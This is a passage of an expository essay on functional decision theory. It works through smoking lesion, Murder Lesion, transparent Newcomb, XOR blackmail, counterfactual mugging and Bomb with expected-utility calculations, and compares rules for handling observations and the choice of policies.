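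Yudkowsky and Soares keep the correlation by letting the lesion change the agent's tastes. They use two utility functions. One values smoking at $1,000, and the other values it at −$1. Since the agent's utilities are part of P, this gives two distributions, P_S for an agent who likes smoking and P_R for one who does not, and therefore two function nodes. The lesion determines which of them controls the act:

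- with the lesion, ACT takes the output of FDT(P_S, G);
- without the lesion, ACT takes the output of FDT(P_R, G).

The lesion has arrows to the act and to cancer, while the function nodes have arrows only to the act. The agent cannot tell by introspection which function she is running.

Suppose she does have the lesion, so that she intervenes on FDT(P_S, G). Let p be her probability that she has the lesion, and q her probability that FDT(P_R, G) outputs "smoke". The intervention changes neither. Her chance of avoiding the cancer is 0.01 with the lesion, which is worth $10,000, and 0.99 without it, which is worth $990,000. The expected utilities are:

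- smoking: p × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000);
- refraining: p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000).

The parts multiplied by 1 − p are identical, because without the lesion the other function would control her act. Smoking is therefore better by p × $1,000, which is the value of smoking times the probability that the function she is setting controls her act. If she thinks she has a 20% chance of having the lesion, the advantage is $200.

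An agent without the lesion does the same calculation with the other utility function. For her, outputting "smoke" is worse by (1 − p) × $1, so she refrains, and the correct value of q is 0. In a population of FDT agents, everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. Smoking and cancer are therefore as strongly correlated as the lesion can make them, but no agent refrains because of the correlation.

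The philosopher Ellery Eells objected that the problem, when fully stated, unrealistically forces agents to choose without knowing their own desires. Yudkowsky and Soares agree and recommend that philosophers stop using the problem.

### Murder Lesion

In this graph, the arrow from the lesion goes to the act and bypasses both function nodes, because FDT(P, G) is a fixed function and a lesion cannot be its parent.

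Levinstein and Soares use this constraint to answer an apparent counterexample to FDT, which they take from Joyce. In Murder Lesion, an agent has a gun aimed at a despot and cares only about whether shooting would leave her fellow citizens better off. A fifth of the population has a brain lesion that steadies the nerve but makes the hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% can bring themselves to shoot, and they always miss, which makes the despot crueller. Of those without it, only 10% shoot, and they always hit. The payoffs are:

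| | Lesion | No lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot | −30 | 10 |
| Don't shoot | 0 | 0 |

An agent who gives the lesion a probability of 0.2 values shooting at 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2. But two thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, so as a CDT agent becomes more confident that she will shoot, she becomes more confident that she will miss, and shooting looks worse. On Joyce's account of how she should deliberate, she ends up giving the lesion a probability of 0.25, at which both options are worth 0.

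Levinstein and Soares reject an FDT graph that replaces the act node in the CDT agent's graph with the function node, because it breaks their constraint. In that graph, the lesion would have an arrow into the function node, and FDT would give the same answer as CDT. They conclude that the story is incomplete for a functional decision theorist, because it does not specify how the lesion and the function jointly produce the act.

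They fill the gap with a model in which everyone runs one of two algorithms. The "shooter" algorithm automatically shoots with probability y, and the "abstainer" algorithm automatically abstains with probability y. Otherwise, each does whatever FDT(P, G) outputs. A person with the lesion has the shooter algorithm with probability x and the abstainer algorithm with probability 1 − x. For a person without the lesion, these probabilities are reversed.

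To compare the two outputs, let K be the contribution of the people who act automatically. It comes from automatic shooters with the lesion, who miss, and automatic shooters without it, who hit:

K = 0.2xy × (−30) + 0.8(1 − x)y × 10

The function's output makes no difference to K. In the remaining cases the function controls the act. Both algorithms defer to it equally often, so the probability of the lesion in those cases is still 0.2. The expected utilities are:

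- output "shoot": K + (1 − y) × (0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10) = K + 2 − 2y;
- output "abstain": K + (1 − y) × 0 = K.

Shooting therefore adds 2 − 2y, so an FDT agent shoots unless y is 1, in which case her function never controls anything. People who shoot may still do worse on average than people who don't. Levinstein and Soares attribute this to the automatic shooters, whose behaviour FDT cannot change.

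The model does not reproduce the story's percentages. If the function outputs "shoot", the proportion who shoot is 1 − (1 − x)y among people with the lesion and 1 − xy among the rest. These proportions add up to 2 − y, which is at least 100%, but the story's 80% and 10% add up to 90%. The story's percentages would therefore have to describe people who decide in some other way.

The verdict also depends on the assumption that people with and without the lesion defer equally often. Suppose instead that an agent whose function outputs "shoot" pulls the trigger only if she has the nerve, which 80% of people with the lesion and 10% of people without it have. This is arguably closer to the story. Outputting "shoot" is then worth 0.2 × 0.8 × (−30) + 0.8 × 0.1 × 10 = −4, and an FDT agent abstains, because being able to carry out a decision to shoot is now a sign of shaky hands. Both graphs satisfy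 the constraint. Levinstein and Soares present their model as one of many, and say that different ways of completing the story can have different correct answers.

### Uncertainty about the graph

An agent who is unsure which graph describes her situation weights the expected utility under each graph by her credence in it. To write this as a formula, Levinstein and Soares let P assign probabilities to graphs as well as to states and actions. With G₁, G₂ and so on as the possible graphs, the value of an action becomes

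U(a) = Σᵢ Σₛ P(Gᵢ) · P(s | doᵢ(fdt(P, G) = a)) · u(o[a, s])

Here doᵢ is the intervention on graph Gᵢ. Levinstein and Soares's formula for CDT has the same form, with the intervention on the act.

For example, suppose y is 0.5 in Murder Lesion. Shooting is then worth 1 more than abstaining in Levinstein and Soares's model, but 4 less in the model where shooting takes nerve. If the agent has credence c in the first model and 1 − c in the second, shooting is better when c − 4(1 − c) is positive, that is, when c is above 0.8.

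The credences P(Gᵢ) are the same for every action, so the agent does not treat her choice as evidence about which graph is correct. In the formula, the name of the function node still contains a single G, although she now has several graphs. Presumably the name should include all the graphs and her credences in them, since her procedure takes these as input, but Levinstein and Soares do not work this out.

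### When the model is wrong

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the theories only in situations that the agents' models describe accurately. They point out that if an agent's model represented a chess game as checkers, her bad moves would be little evidence of how well she makes decisions. Their claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals is likewise restricted to what they call "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand.

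If the model is false, equation 4 still returns the action that is best according to the model. Suppose an agent believes that Newcomb's predictor tracks her decision function, when the predictor looks only at eye colour. She takes one box and forgoes $1,000, although she has applied FDT correctly to a false G. The equation takes P and G as inputs and does not test whether she was reasonable to believe them. The same is true of the equations for EDT and CDT.

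The accuracy assumption weakens one of the standard arguments against EDT. In the smoking lesion problem, EDT agents refrain from smoking because they believe that smoking is correlated with the lesion. But in a population of EDT agents nobody smokes, so the correlation does not exist. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the EDT agent's distribution is inaccurate, and that it would be accurate only if the people around her decided in some other way and she did not know it. They therefore rest their case against EDT on other problems.

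Schwarz doubts that the definition of a fair problem is neutral between the theories, because it relies on outcomes "depending" on behaviour. If the dependence is evidential, EDT will often do better than FDT. A causal decision theorist will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the payoff also depends on what is in the box, which the agent cannot control. Schwarz sees a reading on which FDT agents do better in many fair problems over the long run, but considers that reading tailored to FDT.

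It is also harder to say what makes G accurate than what makes P accurate. Someone could check by counting whether the predictor is right 99% of the time. But a predictor who tracks decision functions and one who looks at eye colour could have the same record, so a model can match every observed frequency and still have the wrong arrows in G.

### Does the graph settle the answer in advance?

FDT's equation yields one-boxing if the agent's graph includes an arrow from her function node to the prediction, and two-boxing if it doesn't. A critic can therefore object that whoever draws the graph has already chosen the answer. The philosopher Will MacAskill, who calls the theory "a promissory note", argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that without an account of which dependences to include, it is indeterminate what follows from FDT, even in the examples meant to motivate it.

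A change between versions of *Cheating Death in Damascus* gives this complaint some support. The 2017 conference version infers the arrow from the predictor's reliability, on the grounds that an accurate predictor must be running an algorithm highly correlated with the agent's. The later journal manuscript explicitly assumes the dependence and presents the blue-eyed agent as a case where the assumption fails.

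The same manuscript discusses Andy Egan's Psychopath Button, a problem that can be graphed in two ways. An agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like a world without them, but she is confident that only a psychopath would press it, and she doesn't want to die. Levinstein and Soares take being a psychopath to consist in how a person would act in various circumstances, so they draw an arrow from the function node to whether she is a psychopath, and she does not press. They mention an alternative in which psychopathy bypasses her reasoning and partly controls her actions directly, like the lesion in Murder Lesion. On that graph, her output does not affect whether she is a psychopath, and she may press if she thinks she probably isn't one. They choose the first graph because they find it the most natural and illustrative.

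MacAskill also argues that the arrows produce arbitrary jumps in what FDT recommends. Suppose a physical process, such as a lesion, both inclines people to one-box and puts money in box B. An FDT agent takes both boxes, because the money does not depend on her function. Now suppose the process instead works through another agent, who checks for it and fills the box if she finds it. MacAskill presumes that defenders of FDT would switch to one-boxing, since someone is now making a prediction, and he finds it implausible that this should matter so much.

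The graph does not require that switch. A person who fills boxes after looking for a lesion is like the predictor who looks at eye colour. That person's decision is downstream of the lesion, and the lesion is not downstream of the function node, so an FDT agent takes both boxes in either case. The same applies to an example in the blog post *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, in which an algorithm checks whether people have the lesion and, if they do, damages their health and makes them more likely to smoke. The algorithm's output is correlated with the agent's but does not depend on it, so she smokes.

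A drawback of this answer is that FDT agents would take both boxes in most realistic versions of Newcomb's problem, although the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on the predictor's method. As MacAskill points out, most ways of predicting people do not involve anything like running their algorithm. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. It is less clear what FDT agents would do when the prediction is based on past behaviour, because a person's earlier choices may be outputs of the same function on similar inputs.

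MacAskill gives a harder version of the argument, using a series of processes that each resemble a predictor slightly more than the last. At some point the arrow appears and the recommendation changes, although the physical difference is tiny. Levinstein and Soares's formula for several graphs makes this change less abrupt. If the agent's credence in the arrow rises gradually along the series, so does the value of one-boxing, and her choice changes where the two options are equal in value, as in any other decision under uncertainty. But this works only if there is a fact about whether the arrow exists. MacAskill denies that there is, arguing that whether two physical processes run the same algorithm depends on how we interpret their inputs and outputs.

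Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the general complaint by saying that CDT also takes its graph as given. If a CDT agent believed that her act caused the prediction, she would take one box, and nobody concludes from this that CDT is empty. Schwarz objects that they ignore most formulations of CDT, many of which do not use Pearl's graphs. This doesn't defeat the reply, because a CDT agent who uses Lewis's formula still needs beliefs about what her act would cause, which the formula does not supply.

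A functional decision theorist cannot choose a graph just because it gives the answer she wants. The function node must have no parents, and the model must reproduce the correlations described in the problem. The arrows must also stay the same when the payoffs change. If the twins in the prisoner's dilemma did better by both defecting than by both cooperating, the same graph that leads FDT agents to cooperate would lead them to defect.

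Disagreement about the arrow from the function node to the prediction also weakens the comparison with CDT. Both sides of the debate over Newcomb's problem agree that the act does not cause the prediction, so an opponent of CDT can draw the causal graph and confirm that a CDT agent takes both boxes. MacDermott and colleagues describe how someone could in principle learn an act's effects by randomly assigning acts to similar agents, but they know of no corresponding experiment for the effects of a function's output.

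## Credences before or after the observation

Before comparing her options, a CDT agent conditions on what she has observed. An FDT agent uses the observation only to select a function node, and she compares the possible settings of that node using the credences she had before the observation.

An FDT agent looking at a full box believes that it is full. But she builds her hypotheticals from P, which still allows the box to be empty, so in some of them she sees an empty box. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this consequence, and some of FDT's strangest advice follows from it.

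### The transparent Newcomb problem

In the transparent Newcomb problem, the predictor fills box B if and only if it predicts that the agent will take only that box on seeing it full. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and the agent sees a full box. A CDT agent conditions on this and calculates that taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 and taking one $1,000,000. An EDT agent gets the same figures, so both take two boxes. The predictor usually foresees this and leaves box B empty.

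The FDT agent intervenes on the node for seeing a full box, FDT(full), and not on the node for seeing an empty box, FDT(empty). Let q be her probability that FDT(empty) is "two boxes". If she sets FDT(full) to "one box", there are two cases:

- The predictor is right (probability 0.99). Box B is full, and she takes it and gets $1,000,000.
- The predictor is wrong (probability 0.01). Box B is empty, so FDT(empty) controls her act, and she gets $1,000 with probability q.

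The expected utility is $990,000 + $10q. If she sets FDT(full) to "two boxes", the cases are:

- The predictor is right (probability 0.99). Box B is empty, FDT(empty) controls her act, and she gets $1,000 with probability q.
- The predictor is wrong (probability 0.01). Box B is full, and she takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000.

The expected utility is $10,010 + $990q. One-boxing is better by at least $979,010, whatever the value of q. (The correct value is 1. Her output on seeing an empty box has no effect on the prediction, so in that situation she may as well take the $1,000.)

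In the hypothetical for two-boxing, she has a 99% chance of never seeing a full box. In that case, the output she is evaluating does not affect her act and affects the outcome only through the prediction.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this problem is equivalent to Parfit's hitchhiker. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver who can detect lies with 99% accuracy will take her to the city only if she is going to pay $1,000 when they arrive. She values her life at $1,000,000. Adding $1,000 to every outcome makes dying in the desert worth $1,000, arriving and paying worth $1,000,000, and arriving without paying worth $1,001,000. These are the payoffs of the transparent problem with q = 1. Yet some philosophers would pay the driver and also take both boxes, which Yudkowsky and Soares regard as a sign that intuitions about such cases depend on how they are framed.

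The 2017 paper prints the quantity the agent maximises here as

E(V | do(FDT(P̲, G̲, full) = a), OBS = full)

with one bracket missing. The term "OBS = full" does not appear in equation 4, and the calculation does not use it. Including it would reverse the verdict. Setting FDT(full) to "two boxes" makes a full box very unlikely, but conditioning on a full box then discards every case except the one where the predictor made a mistake. Two-boxing would be worth $1,001,000 and one-boxing $1,000,000, as they are for a CDT agent. If the predictor were perfect, the formula would have no value for two-boxing at all, because the condition would have probability zero. Since the text around the formula says that the agent does not react to observations by conditioning, the term is almost certainly a slip, perhaps carried over from the formulas for CDT and EDT just above it.

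### When the observation can simply be conditioned on

MacAskill objects in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that using prior credences leads to absurd choices in ordinary life. Suppose an agent expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but then tasted both and preferred hummus. MacAskill argues that she should still choose avocado if she uses her prior credences.

Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, replied in the comments that the objection overlooks the function's input. The agent is choosing an output for the case where she has learned that she prefers hummus. Suppose her prior probability for this case was 0.3. The node for that input controls her lunch only in this case, where she would enjoy hummus more, so "hummus" is the better output even by her prior credences.

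This reasoning applies whenever the node for x makes a difference only through what she does after observing x. The expected utility of an output then splits into two parts:

E(V | do(FDT(x) = a)) = P(x) · E(V | do(FDT(x) = a), OBS = x) + P(not x) · E(V | OBS ≠ x)

The second part and the factor P(x) in the first part are the same for every a, so the options rank as they would if she conditioned on x. For most everyday decisions, an FDT agent can therefore update on her evidence in the usual way and get the right answer.

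The split fails if her output on seeing x affects the chance that she sees x, as in the transparent Newcomb problem. It also fails if that output affects what happens to her when she sees something else.

### Three ways to combine an observation with an intervention

Since FDT keeps the do operator, someone might expect it to use observations as CDT does. There are at least three rules to consider:

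- Rule A: set the function node using the prior credences, and never condition on the observation.
- Rule B: set the function node, then condition the resulting distribution on the observation.
- Rule C: condition the prior credences on the observation, then set the function node and recompute everything downstream of it, including the observation.

The order of the two steps makes no difference for a CDT agent. As *Operationalizing FDT* explains, the variables downstream of her act lie in her future, so she cannot have observed any of them yet. But a function node can have effects in the past through predictions, so an FDT agent may already have observed something downstream of the node she is about to set.

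Rule B is close to EDT. The function node has no parents, so setting it has the same effect on the rest of the model as conditioning on it. An agent who sets the node and then conditions on what she sees has in effect conditioned on both. An EDT agent conditions on her act and what she sees, so the two rules agree whenever the act is certain to match the function's output. If the stray term belonged in the formula, FDT would lose most of what distinguishes it from EDT.

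#### Transparent Newcomb under each rule

The calculations above show that an agent using rule A takes one box and an agent using rule B takes two.

Under rule C, the verdict depends on what the agent expected of herself. Let r be her probability, before she looked, that FDT(full) is "one box". A full box is evidence about whether the predictor is right this time. After seeing it, her probability that the predictor is right becomes

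0.99r / (0.99r + 0.01(1 − r))

If r was 0.5, the probability that the predictor is right is 0.99, and one-boxing is far better. But if r was 0.001, that probability falls to about 0.09, so the predictor most likely filled the box by mistake. The agent then calculates that if her output were "one box", the mistaken predictor would probably have left box B empty, so she takes both boxes. The two options are equally good when r is about 1%. An agent who starts out sure which option she will take therefore takes that option.

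#### XOR blackmail under each rule

Yudkowsky and Soares take this problem from a 2015 paper by Soares and Benja Fallenstein. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if exactly one of these statements holds:

- she has no termites, and she will pay on receiving the letter;
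- she has termites, and she will not pay on receiving the letter.

(In logic, XOR, or "exclusive or", means "exactly one of the two".) She receives the letter, which explains all this. Let t be her prior probability of termites, which her actions cannot change.

Under rule A, if she sets her output to "pay", the letter comes only when there are no termites. She then loses $1,000,000 with probability t and $1,000 with probability 1 − t. If she sets it to "refuse", the letter comes only when there are termites, and she loses $1,000,000 with probability t and nothing otherwise. Refusing is better by $1,000 × (1 − t).

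Under rule B, she conditions on the letter after setting her output. "Pay" then implies that she has no termites and loses $1,000, and "refuse" implies that she has them and loses $1,000,000. She therefore pays, as an EDT agent does, although paying does not affect whether she has termites.

Under rule C, the letter first changes her probability of termites from t to t′. Setting her output doesn't change t′, because the termites are not downstream of it. Refusing is better by $1,000 × (1 − t′), so she refuses unless t′ is 1, in which case she is indifferent. t′ is 1 if she was certain beforehand that she would refuse, since the letter then proves that she has termites.

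*Cheating Death in Damascus* reaches the right verdict for FDT with a slightly different calculation. Levinstein and Soares value paying at −$1,001,000 × t − $1,000 × (1 − t) and refusing at −$1,000,000 × t, so refusing is always better by $1,000. Their value for paying subtracts $1,000 even when the agent has termites, although an agent whose output is "pay" receives no letter in that case and so pays nothing. If t is 0.01, for example, their value for paying is −$11,000 and the correct value is −$10,990. The values differ because Levinstein and Soares assign an outcome to each pair of an action and a state, and so treat the output "pay" as a payment in every state. With the correct value, refusing is still better for any t below 1.

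#### Counterfactual mugging under each rule

Vladimir Nesov posed this problem on the forum LessWrong in 2009. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid the $100 after tails. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor asks for the money.

Suppose the predictor is perfect. Under rule A, the output "pay" is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 and "refuse" is worth $0, so she pays. Under rules B and C, she conditions on tails and compares losing $100 with losing nothing, so she refuses. Rules B and C agree here because the coin is not downstream of her function node, so the order of the steps makes no difference. Rule A gives a different answer because the output for tails also determines what she receives after heads.

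| Problem | Rule A: prior credences only | Rule B: intervene, then condition | Rule C: condition, then intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent Newcomb, box B full | One box | Two boxes | One box, unless she thought one-boxing less than about 1% likely |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |

Yudkowsky and Soares's account of observations commits them to rule A. They do not discuss counterfactual mugging, the only problem in the table where rule A's answer differs from every other rule's, but equation 4 implies that an FDT agent pays.

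*Operationalizing FDT* considers a rule similar to rule C, in which the agent forgets any observation downstream of the function node and keeps the rest. In the transparent Newcomb problem, she forgets that the box is full, so she learns nothing about the predictor's accuracy and takes one box regardless of what she expected herself to do. In counterfactual mugging, she remembers how the coin landed, because the coin is not downstream of the function node, and she refuses to pay. This rule would give the verdicts that Yudkowsky and Soares defend in the transparent Newcomb problem and XOR blackmail without committing them to paying in counterfactual mugging.

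### Blackmail and the blackmailer's mistakes

The rules also give different answers in mechanical blackmail, another problem from Soares and Fallenstein. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and the agent $1,000,000 each if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the agent sends her $1,000, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She therefore runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. The agent has received a letter saying that the program is running.

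Suppose the blackmailer has probability e of wrongly predicting that someone who would refuse will pay. Under rule A, setting the output to "pay" means the blackmail always happens and costs $1,000. Setting it to "refuse" means the blackmail happens with probability e and costs $1,000,000 when it does, an expected loss of e × $1,000,000. Refusing is therefore better as long as e is below 0.001.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider the case where e is 0.0009. Refusing costs $900 in expectation, so an FDT agent refuses even after receiving the letter. They then say she pays if the chance of error is 0.011%. This looks like another slip, because refusing costs only $110 at that rate. They may have meant 0.11%, at which refusing would cost $1,100.

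An agent using rule B pays at any error rate above zero, because once she has the letter, refusing is certain to cost her $1,000,000. Under rule C, the agent's choice depends on what she expected to do before the letter arrived. If she was sure that she would refuse, the letter shows that the blackmailer made a mistake and would have sent it anyway, so she should pay. If she was sure that she would pay, the letter is no evidence of a mistake, and she should refuse. With e at 0.0009, she refuses only if she was at least 90% sure that she would pay. An agent who understands her own reasoning can't consistently hold either expectation, because each leads her to do the opposite. Rule A avoids this because the intervention overrides the probability she gave to the output she is choosing, whereas under rule C that probability still affects what she infers from the letter.

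### The case for prior credences

Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments for one-boxing in the transparent Newcomb problem, and all of them support using prior credences more generally.

One argument is about precommitment. If CDT and EDT agents knew in advance that they would face the problem, they would bind themselves to take one box. Yudkowsky and Soares think that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as if one had. Binding takes foresight and sometimes money, but an FDT agent gets the benefit without either.

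Economists usually assume that a rational agent never expects free information to make her worse off. An EDT agent violates this assumption in the transparent Newcomb problem. If she can see the boxes, she takes both and expects $11,000. If she wears a blindfold, and the predictor foresees what she will do while wearing it, she faces the ordinary Newcomb problem, takes one box and expects $990,000. She would therefore pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT agents never assign negative value to information, because they act as they would have precommitted to act.

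The third argument, on which they think the other two depend, is that FDT agents end up with more utility. CDT and EDT agents almost always find box B empty, while FDT agents almost always find it full. Schwarz replies that among agents who are looking at a full box, those who follow CDT leave with $1,001,000 and those who follow FDT leave with $1,000,000. FDT agents do better only if we also count how often each kind of agent sees a full box. Schwarz agrees that counting this can make sense, but thinks it answers an engineer's question about what kind of agent to build.

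MacAskill draws a similar distinction in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. On the view he calls global causal decision theory, we can evaluate acts and characters separately by their effects. It may be best to be the sort of person who refuses blackmail, even though refusing is the wrong act once the blackmail letter has arrived. A defender of this view can accept the whole precommitment argument except the step from "she should have bound herself" to "she should act as if she had". Yudkowsky and Soares reject this separation because they think a correct theory should recommend its own use, and CDT advises an agent to stop following CDT in future problems of this kind.

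In the comments on MacAskill's critique, a MIRI employee who edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* uses a bet to illustrate the disadvantage of conditioning. A predictor offers a bet on a fair coin, paying $2 for every $1 the agent stakes, but it pays its losses only if it predicts that the agent would pay hers. An agent using prior credences gains 50 cents on average for each dollar staked. An agent who conditions on having lost sees no reason to pay, so the predictor won't pay her when she wins.

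*Operationalizing FDT* gives a different reason for not updating, which concerns agents with several copies. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she never remembers an earlier waking. Suppose that on waking she raises her probability of tails to 2/3, because tails involves more wakings, and also reasons that her choice settles how she bets on every waking. A bet on tails then counts twice, so she will accept odds of 4 to 1 on tails, although the correct odds for a bet at each waking are 2 to 1. Keeping her credence at 1/2 removes the double counting. The post nevertheless calls it very unfortunate that FDT is incompatible with ordinary updating.

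### Bomb

MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory must satisfy Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that an agent who is certain of each option's outcome should choose the option with the most utility. He uses a case called Bomb to show that FDT violates this principle.

An agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Left is free but contains a bomb, which will burn her to death if she takes it. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her and put the bomb in Left if and only if the simulation chose Right. It errs once in a trillion trillion cases. In a note, it told her that it had predicted she would take Right. She is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor. CDT and EDT agents take Right and pay the $100, but according to MacAskill, an FDT agent takes Left and burns to death.

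The verdict follows from equation 4 if the simulated agent saw what she sees. Suppose she values not burning at L dollars. If she sets her output on seeing the bomb to "Left", the predictor almost certainly leaves Left empty and she loses nothing, but she burns with probability 10⁻²⁴, so her expected loss is L × 10⁻²⁴ dollars. If she sets it to "Right", the predictor almost certainly puts the bomb in Left and she loses $100. "Left" is therefore better unless L is above 10²⁶.

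Bomb has the same structure as mechanical blackmail. In both, the predictor creates a threat if it predicts that the agent will pay to avoid it, and defying the threat is disastrous only if the predictor was wrong. Someone who would refuse the blackmailer because the predictor is unlikely to be wrong needs a reason to treat Bomb differently. But refusing blackmail may be attractive because it discourages extortion, and Bomb has no blackmailer who profits from payment.

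FDT's recommendation depends on what the simulation saw, which the original description doesn't specify. A commenter on the critique points out that if the simulation saw an empty Left box, it would have taken Left, so a bomb can only mean that the predictor made a mistake. In FDT's terms, the prediction then depends on the node for seeing an empty box, but the agent is setting the node for seeing a bomb. Her output has no effect on whether the bomb is there, so she takes Right. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) instead specifies that the predictor considered what she would do on seeing a bomb in Left. In that version, FDT recommends Left.

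Demski accepts the recommendation and defends it. As the problem is described, an agent who takes Left on seeing a bomb has almost no chance of ever seeing one. If she does see one, blaming her policy is like blaming a gambler who lost a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour. Demski also compares it to calling people foolish for boarding a plane that later crashed.

These comparisons leave out a difference in timing. The gambler and the passengers chose before they knew how things would turn out, but the agent in Bomb already knows when she chooses. If the passengers could leave the plane once they knew that it was going to crash, nobody would tell them to stay on board because flying is safe on average. The two sides disagree about whether the agent should act on the earlier odds. MacAskill doesn't find it compelling to judge a choice by how well the agent does in possible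 worlds other than her own.

Soares (2022), in *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, instead denies that theories like FDT pass up guaranteed payoffs. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a critic says that the agent at the cash machine can keep her money for certain, since she is already in the city. Soares answers that if the driver predicted her correctly, being in the city without paying is not a possible outcome, so an agent who imagines not paying should imagine dying in the desert. On this view she does take the option with the highest payoff, and the disagreement is about what would happen if she didn't pay. Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher to whom Soares addressed the notes, suggests that a critic could then object that the theory is wrong about what would happen, which might be a worse fault than giving odd advice. Soares agrees that this objection is legitimate.

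Soares handles imperfect predictors by splitting a problem into the case where the predictor was right and the case where it was wrong, finding the best act in each, and combining the results. In Bomb, "Left" is better by $100 if the predictor was right, and "Right" is better by L − $100 if it was wrong. Soares says all the leading theories agree about how to combine the cases, but combining them requires a probability for each. On the agent's prior credences, the predictor was almost certainly right, but if she conditions on seeing the bomb and supposes that she takes Left, it was certainly wrong. Splitting the problem therefore doesn't settle which credences she should use.

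Schwarz raises the same difficulty about blackmail. Once someone is blackmailing the agent, she can no longer choose a future in which nobody blackmails her. Schwarz also notes that FDT can evaluate an act by looking only at situations where the agent does not perform it. This happens in mechanical blackmail with a perfect predictor, because no letter arrives in the hypothetical for refusing, so the agent has nothing to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that equation 4 compares outputs rather than acts, and that an output can have effects in situations where it does not control anyone's body. But then the agent's only reason to refuse is what happens in situations she knows she is not in.

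The commenter who asked what the simulation saw also brings up the agent's values. If the simulation sees a bomb too, the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation or the real person. Suppose she cares only about whichever of the two she is. If she is the simulation, her choice makes no difference to her, and if she is the real person, Left will kill her, so she should take Right. FDT cannot easily represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to outcomes of the whole situation, regardless of which person in it is "me".

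### Which moment's credences count as prior?

Equation 4 needs a distribution P that does not yet take the observation into account, but an agent's credences change over her life, so more than one earlier distribution could fit. Yudkowsky and Soares define x as an observation history drawn from a countable set of possible histories. On a literal reading, x includes everything the agent has ever observed, and P is what she believed before she observed anything.

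In their examples, however, P represents the agent's credences when the problem begins. In the transparent Newcomb problem, P already includes the rules, the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, which the agent must have learned from somewhere, and x contains only the sight of the full box. Their general account of a world-model makes it less clear which credences to use, since it allows M to be a distribution "updated on her observations thus far". They also say that it may be hard to construct a consistent initial P for an agent with beliefs about her own actions, and leave this problem open.

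It often makes no difference where x begins. The agent can move an earlier observation from x into P whenever her present output affects neither the chance of that observation nor what happens without it. This follows from the equation that splits expected utility into two parts. In other cases, where x begins can change the verdict. Suppose the agent in counterfactual mugging first hears of the arrangement when the predictor asks for $100. If P is what she believes once she knows the rules but not how the coin landed, paying is worth $4,950. If P is what she believed the day before, she also has to consider other predictors she might have met, such as one who gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay in a counterfactual mugging. She should refuse if she thought she was more than about half as likely to meet this predictor as the one she actually met. The problem description doesn't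 specify this relative probability.

Demski proposes that every decision problem should specify how agents come to be in it, and that the agent should use the probabilities this specification supplies. In Bomb, these include the predictor's tiny error rate, so the agent should evaluate her options as they stood before the prediction. Demski regards this as the criterion by which FDT is supposed to do well, though MacAskill remarks that the 2017 paper never states it. The criterion gives a clear answer for an invented problem whose author has supplied the probabilities, but an agent in the real world has to decide for herself where her problem began.

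The agent also has to decide what counts as an observation. In one variant of counterfactual mugging, the predictor uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin. Before she works out the digit, she thinks it equally likely to be odd or even. She then learns the digit by reasoning, and equation 4 does not specify whether the result belongs in P or in x. She pays if P still treats odd and even as equally likely, and refuses if P contains the result. *Operationalizing FDT* recommends updating on logical arguments but never on observations, so its agent refuses unless she has made some further commitment. The post acknowledges that this requires an arbitrary line between working something out in one's head and reading it off a calculator.

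## Choosing a policy instead of an action

Equation 4 evaluates one output at a time. An FDT agent who sees a full box sets FDT(full) to each action in turn and leaves FDT(empty) at whatever probability P gives it. In footnotes 7 and 16, Yudkowsky and Soares call this a simplification. In the version they prefer, the agent chooses the best policy, a complete mapping from observations to actions, and then applies it to what she has observed. They say the difference matters only in certain dilemmas with several agents and doesn't affect their paper.

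They do not write out the policy version as an equation, but footnote 16 says that the agent intervenes on a node FDT(−) whose value is a policy. In the notation of equation 4, a reconstruction is:

π* = argmax over π in Π of E(V | do(FDT(P̲, G̲) = π))

FDT(P, G, x) = π*(x)

Here Π is the set of all policies, and π(x) is the action that policy π assigns to observation x. The function node's name no longer contains x, because the node's value now gives an action for every observation. The agent uses x only in the second line, after she has compared the policies.

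If there are |A| actions and |X| possible observations, there are |A| to the power of |X| policies. The transparent Newcomb problem has two of each, and so four policies:

| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| One box | Two boxes | $990,010 |
| One box | One box | $990,000 |
| Two boxes | Two boxes | $11,000 |
| Two boxes | One box | $10,010 |

The best policy is to take one box if box B is full and two if it is empty. The action version leads to the same choices, because the best output for each observation does not depend on the output for the other.

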